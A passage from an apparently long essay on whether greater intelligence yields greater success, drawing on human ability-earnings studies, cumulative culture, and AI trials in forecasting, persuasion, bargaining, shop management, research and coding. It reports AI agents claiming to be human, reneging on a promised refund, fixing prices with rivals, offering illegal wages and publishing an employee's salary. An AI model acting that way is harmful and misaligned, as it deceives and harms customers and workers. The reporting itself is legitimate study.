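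Very high earners would be only moderately above average in ability even if ability kept rising with wages. If the two had a correlation of 0.4 and both followed a bell curve, the top 1 percent of earners would average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in wages but only 0.4 × 2.67 = 1.07 above it in ability. People at the 90th percentile of wages would average only 0.5 standard deviations above the mean in ability, so this arithmetic doesn't explain why ability stopped rising with wages.

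That part of the result may not hold elsewhere. In a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) made the same comparison with several hundred thousand Finnish conscripts. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish results looked nearly identical. Within the top tenth, ability in Finland rose faster with earnings than it did lower down. The top 1 percent of earners had test scores at the 80th percentile on average, 12 percentiles higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings.

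Both armies reported scores on a nine-point scale, whose top category usually contains about 4 percent of people, so the scale can't distinguish the very intelligent from the extremely intelligent. This doesn't explain the Swedish result, because Terviö found the rise in Finland with the same kind of scale. The difference might arise because Terviö's data include income from a man's own business as well as wages, but he calls the reason a mystery. He also found that scores on a separate test of traits such as self-confidence and leadership motivation rose with earnings in much the same way as intelligence scores did. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.41, so intelligence is evidently not the only quality that goes with higher earnings.

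### What explorers did not know

Each of these studies compares people in the same society, who can use its schools, tools and knowledge. But societies have become far more powerful without any obvious change in people's brains. Human skulls from more than 100,000 years ago held brains about as large as ours, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. Before farming, there were probably fewer than ten million people on Earth.

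The claim that people 50,000 years ago were as intelligent as we are is inferred from their skulls, tools and descendants, since we can't test them. They also had more power than the argument suggests. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, report that people had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. No other land vertebrate has spread so widely.

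Boyd and colleagues think that people owe this success to cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that build up over generations until they exceed what one person could invent. As evidence, they cite the fate of European explorers. In 1845 John Franklin sailed to the Arctic with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. When food ran short, the men tried to escape on foot, and all 129 died, as Robert Boyd recounts in *Culture*.

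The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for centuries, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". But getting food there took a lot of knowledge. To catch a seal in winter, a hunter had to find its breathing hole under the snow, smell whether the seal still used it, and explore its shape with a curved piece of antler. He then covered most of the hole, tied a bit of down over the rest, and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He also needed a harpoon with a detachable head and five layers of footwear. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and his crew survived.

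Franklin's men may also have been ill. *Cannibalism*, a medical review, lists lead poisoning, botulism and scurvy among the proposed causes of their deaths. Feeding 129 people by hunting is also much harder than feeding Amundsen's crew of seven, regardless of what the hunters know.

A second case from Boyd and colleagues is stronger because it concerns local people. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit group in north-west Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or three-pronged fishing spears. They remembered these tools and could have used them, but for about forty years they failed to reinvent them, and their numbers fell. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them to make the tools. The group adopted the tools immediately and began to grow.

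People can also follow useful practices without understanding them. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by soaking and toasting it for a long time. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* points out that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still cause serious harm in the long run. A clever cook trying to save time might stop once the bitterness was gone and slowly poison her family. People found the right method through the experience of many over a long time, without any one of them having to be a genius.

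### Culture as a cognitive ability

Defenders of Bostrom can reply that learning from others is itself a mental ability. Chimpanzees have had as much time as humans to build up a culture, and even those raised in human homes didn't acquire a human one. Boyd and colleagues accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and reasoning about causes, but they deny that such abilities explain human success by themselves. Bostrom could accept most of this and say that a modest change in the brain made cumulative culture possible, and that culture then produced the rest of human success.

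A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* asks why the decisive change behind human success should have been in general intelligence rather than in the ability to store and communicate information. An engineer trying to repeat that success would need to know which to improve.

Individual intelligence and culture may also depend on each other. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (2026) concludes that learning from others reliably takes hold only among agents of intermediate mental capacity. Agents with too little capacity don't give one another good enough information to copy, and those with a lot can manage without copying. On this view, some individual intelligence has to come before culture. *The origins of human cumulative culture* puts more weight on social life. It argues that hunter-gatherers' way of life helped produce the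 mental abilities behind culture, because moving around and cooperating with people outside their families favoured teaching and accurate copying.

If the cultural explanation is right, training on human writing makes it easier for a language model to succeed, because the model gains knowledge that people have already built up, as Amundsen did from the Netsilik. Writing alone doesn't give it the skills that people pass on by showing each other, such as sewing a waterproof boot.

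### Beyond the human range

The correlations between test scores and success come from people, and it isn't clear that they would hold for a much more intelligent machine. Hardly anyone scores even four standard deviations above average, so there is no reason to trust an extrapolation to a machine that scores ten above. With a correlation of 0.3, that extrapolation would predict that the machine is only three standard deviations above the human average in success, like the top person in about 740.

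An IQ score may not mean anything for a machine that outscores everyone, because the scale shows where a person stands among other people. Bensinger quotes Bostrom on a hypothetical AI with an IQ of 6,455: "We would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do." It might just have a collection of special tricks for solving the puzzles in intelligence tests.

Studies of people may understate what intelligence can do because of range restriction. If Yudkowsky is right that human brains are all much alike, these studies compare people within a narrow range of intelligence, and much larger differences could matter far more. But human success also depends on things that a more intelligent machine would still need, such as materials, other people's cooperation and the results of slow experiments. The human studies can't show how much greater intelligence would help once a lack of these things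 was the main limit on success.

Comparing species covers a much wider range of intelligence, but only one species has built cities and rockets. Besides evolving larger brains, its ancestors came to walk upright, which freed their hands for tools, and to talk, teach and cooperate with strangers. Elephants have large brains and live in close groups, but have no hands or language with which to develop technology. We therefore can't tell from the human case alone how much power a gain in intelligence would have brought without the other changes.

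## Whether AI systems that learn more achieve more in practice

Companies and researchers have begun to test AI systems on practical tasks, so forecasters can now use those results, as well as evidence from people and other species, to judge how ability relates to success. The tasks range from answering a single question to running a shop for months. AI systems generally do best when the goal is narrow and the result comes quickly.

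### Forecasting and persuasion

A forecaster only has to state a probability, and the Brier score measures its accuracy. The score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who gives 80 percent to an event that happens scores 0.2² = 0.04, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

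The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest on questions that have no answer yet, so no model can have read the answers during training. In October 2025 its adjusted Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. The best models had by then overtaken ordinary members of the public, who had been ahead a year earlier. The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament held in the summer of 2025, a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants. Newer models clearly forecast better, though their forecasts have a practical effect only if somebody acts on them.

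Persuasion requires a response from another person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a randomly assigned AI model or human persuader, and rated it again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes. The humans included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and were paid for an average of eight hours of research. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

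The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from saying more rather than arguing better. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, though it still equalled some of the best debaters in the world. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinions very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

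In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised 6.6 pence more per person and Claude raised 21.3 pence more. Participants were assigned at random, so differences between them can't easily explain this result.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the chats about policy. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had also agreed to chat with a stranger for pay, whereas a real campaign would first have to get people's attention for a quarter of an hour.

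### Bargaining with a stronger or a weaker model

Most trials compare AI with people, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared a stronger model with a weaker one. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The company ran the market four times, and in two of the runs each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

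This is some of the clearest evidence that a more capable model gets better results, because the people, goods and instructions were the same. But an agent can only get a better price at the other agent's expense, so if everyone had Opus, sellers could not all get more while buyers all paid less.

The users didn't notice the difference. Among the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time if they chose at random. People who choose a model by how satisfied they feel may therefore not choose the one that serves them best.

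### Running a shop

A shopkeeper has to pursue several goals for months, and mistakes add up. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers two phases of a small shop in the company's office, where a Claude model set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers. Anthropic's partner, the start-up Andon Labs, then opened a real shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and needed help with permits.

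| Trial | Model | Financial result | Notable failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase (2025) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money over time | Sold metal cubes well below cost; claimed to be a human in a blue blazer |
| Office shop, second phase (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Nearly agreed to an illegal contract for onions; offered a wage below the legal minimum |
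| San Francisco shop (2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the opening | Down $62,000 after four months | Scheduled nobody for the opening; published an employee's salary |

Between the first two phases, the agent became much better at finding goods and setting profitable prices. It isn't clear how much of this came from the newer models, because Anthropic also let the agent see what it had paid for each item, gave it a web browser and a customer database, and made it check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The company considered these checks among its most effective changes. Employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts.

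A second AI agent, which Anthropic added as chief executive, helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80 percent, but it tripled refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers eight times as often as it refused. Since it used the same model as the shopkeeper, it had the same weaknesses.

The AI systems kept giving in to people across all three trials. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays a New York Times report, says that Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Keeping track of commitments also remained a problem. Luna eventually dismissed a worker who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna first had to be reminded of the lateness policy it had written. This looks like the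 lack of lasting learning that critics find in language models, which matters more in a job lasting months than in a game lasting minutes.

The financial loss is weaker evidence than the management errors, because four months' rent comes to $30,000, many new shops lose money, and nobody gave a human manager the same budget on the same street. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a more successful start in Stockholm, but only two weeks after an agent took over the café, when curiosity may have brought in many of the customers. *When an AI agent opens a new store* reports that one of Andon Labs' founders said Luna could do each task individually but might lack something more strategic.

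Simulations allow a fairer comparison of models because each model gets the same business. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports balances of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than any of these models made.

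Opus 4.6 earned part of its lead by breaking rules. It promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and didn't pay it, and in a version with competitors it arranged to fix the price of water. Andon Labs' short post *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that the later Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, but also calls it more aligned, meaning closer to what its developers want. If the model earned less because it cheated less, the lower profit does not indicate less ability. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then averaged $11,182 in a contest against two rival models. However, scores against rivals aren't comparable with scores from the ordinary version.

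Financial trading has a single clear goal, but luck strongly affects the result. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 percent, while GPT-5 lost more than 60 percent. Because each model had only one short run and traded with a lot of borrowed money, the ranking is almost no evidence of which model trades better.

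### Research on questions without a known answer

AI companies often publish demonstrations of long projects that outsiders can't check. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, point out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google released neither the code nor the records of the run, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the agents had copied from operating systems on the internet.

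In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) designed a test that makes copying much harder. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how far people can control the personalities that language models display, and the other was how a model could detect that new data differ from the data it learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

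The agents did all the engineering, although most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' ideas, but within ten hours they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers identified many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more time and money would probably not have helped much.

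Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so a fault in one model or harness is a less likely explanation. Both models came before GPT-6 Astra, and Kirgis and colleagues have not yet reported results for newer systems.

The contrast with Astra's success at unfamiliar games is still informative, because a player can see at once whether a move worked and whether the game is won. When an experiment fails, a researcher has to decide whether the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small, and the data don't show which.

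### From more code to more profit

Programming is one of the most common uses of AI at work, but programmers' own reports can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. METR randomly chose which of 246 tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, the slowdown had probably disappeared, but the new estimate was unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

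Companies seldom assign AI tools at random, so most studies of whole firms compare workers before and after they start using the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had called for productivity to double. The study counted pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers submit for review.

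Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues whose use of AI hasn't changed go from 20 to 24. Her output is 1.5 times as high and theirs 1.2 times, so the study's estimate of AI's effect is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, an increase of 25 percent. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected everybody, such as pressure from management, but not of changes that happened only to the adopters, such as an enthusiast starting to work harder in the same month she takes up AI.

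Output per developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, and He and colleagues' main estimate attributes a 46 percent increase to AI use. Two stricter methods gave average effects of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero, though they think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also looked for jumps in output after the release of three stronger Claude models, but found an equally large apparent effect when they tested an invented release date in a month with no new model. The study therefore can't show whether better models made developers more productive.

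The extra code created more work for reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but the study did not measure what the added code was worth.

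More code helps a company only if the rest of the work keeps up. Before a release, someone has to decide what to build, fit the pieces together and test them. People will then download the program only if they want it.

Surveys can track what companies say they are doing with AI, but they are weak evidence about its effect on profit, because managers rarely know what their profit would have been without AI.

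### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offered a way to think about results like these in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much an extra worker or machine adds when everything else stays the same, and he asked the same about extra intelligence. He named five things that can hold it back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** A persuader learns the result of a chat in minutes, but a shopkeeper waits days for deliveries and months to find out whether a range of goods sells.
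- **Missing data.** A forecaster can't reason her way to the result of a poll that nobody has taken.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that tiny differences grow into large ones, which puts a limit on anyone's forecasts.
- **Human constraints.** Luna needed permits, and new software needs reviewers who approve it and customers who want it.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, though none of these trials came near such a limit.

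The list explains the software results well, because AI speeds up the writing of code but the remaining steps depend on other people. It explains the failures in the shops and the research projects less well. Luna could have refused a request for time off, and the research agents had money left for larger experiments. These systems lacked judgement, memory or firmness, so a more capable or better-trained system might do much better under the same external limits.

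### Whether the limits will last

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who also worked on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, expect the limits to last for decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that companies must turn each new ability into a product, reorganise their work around it and satisfy regulators, and that a cleverer model doesn't make these steps much faster. Electric power took about forty years to raise factory productivity substantially because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

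They also doubt that performance much above the human level is possible in some tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments are some evidence against the second prediction, but giving away part of a £1 bonus barely goes against a person's interests, and the tie at equal speed is consistent with expert debaters already being close to the limit. In the forecasting scores from October 2025, the best humans were still ahead.

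Amodei accepts that such limits will matter a great deal at first, but he expects intelligent systems to later find ways around many of them, except physical laws. For example, a better biologist might get results sooner by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals.

The company that He and colleagues studied illustrates both positions on a small scale. Human review became a bottleneck, and within months the company had moved much of it to machines. But the company still took ten months to double its output, even though conditions were unusually favourable, with unlimited access to AI tools and a management that wanted the change. The gain from AI was 44 percent in newer code but only about 12 percent in code written before 2022, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Hospitals, banks and governments have far more old systems than a software company does,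 and their regulators may not accept an automated reviewer.
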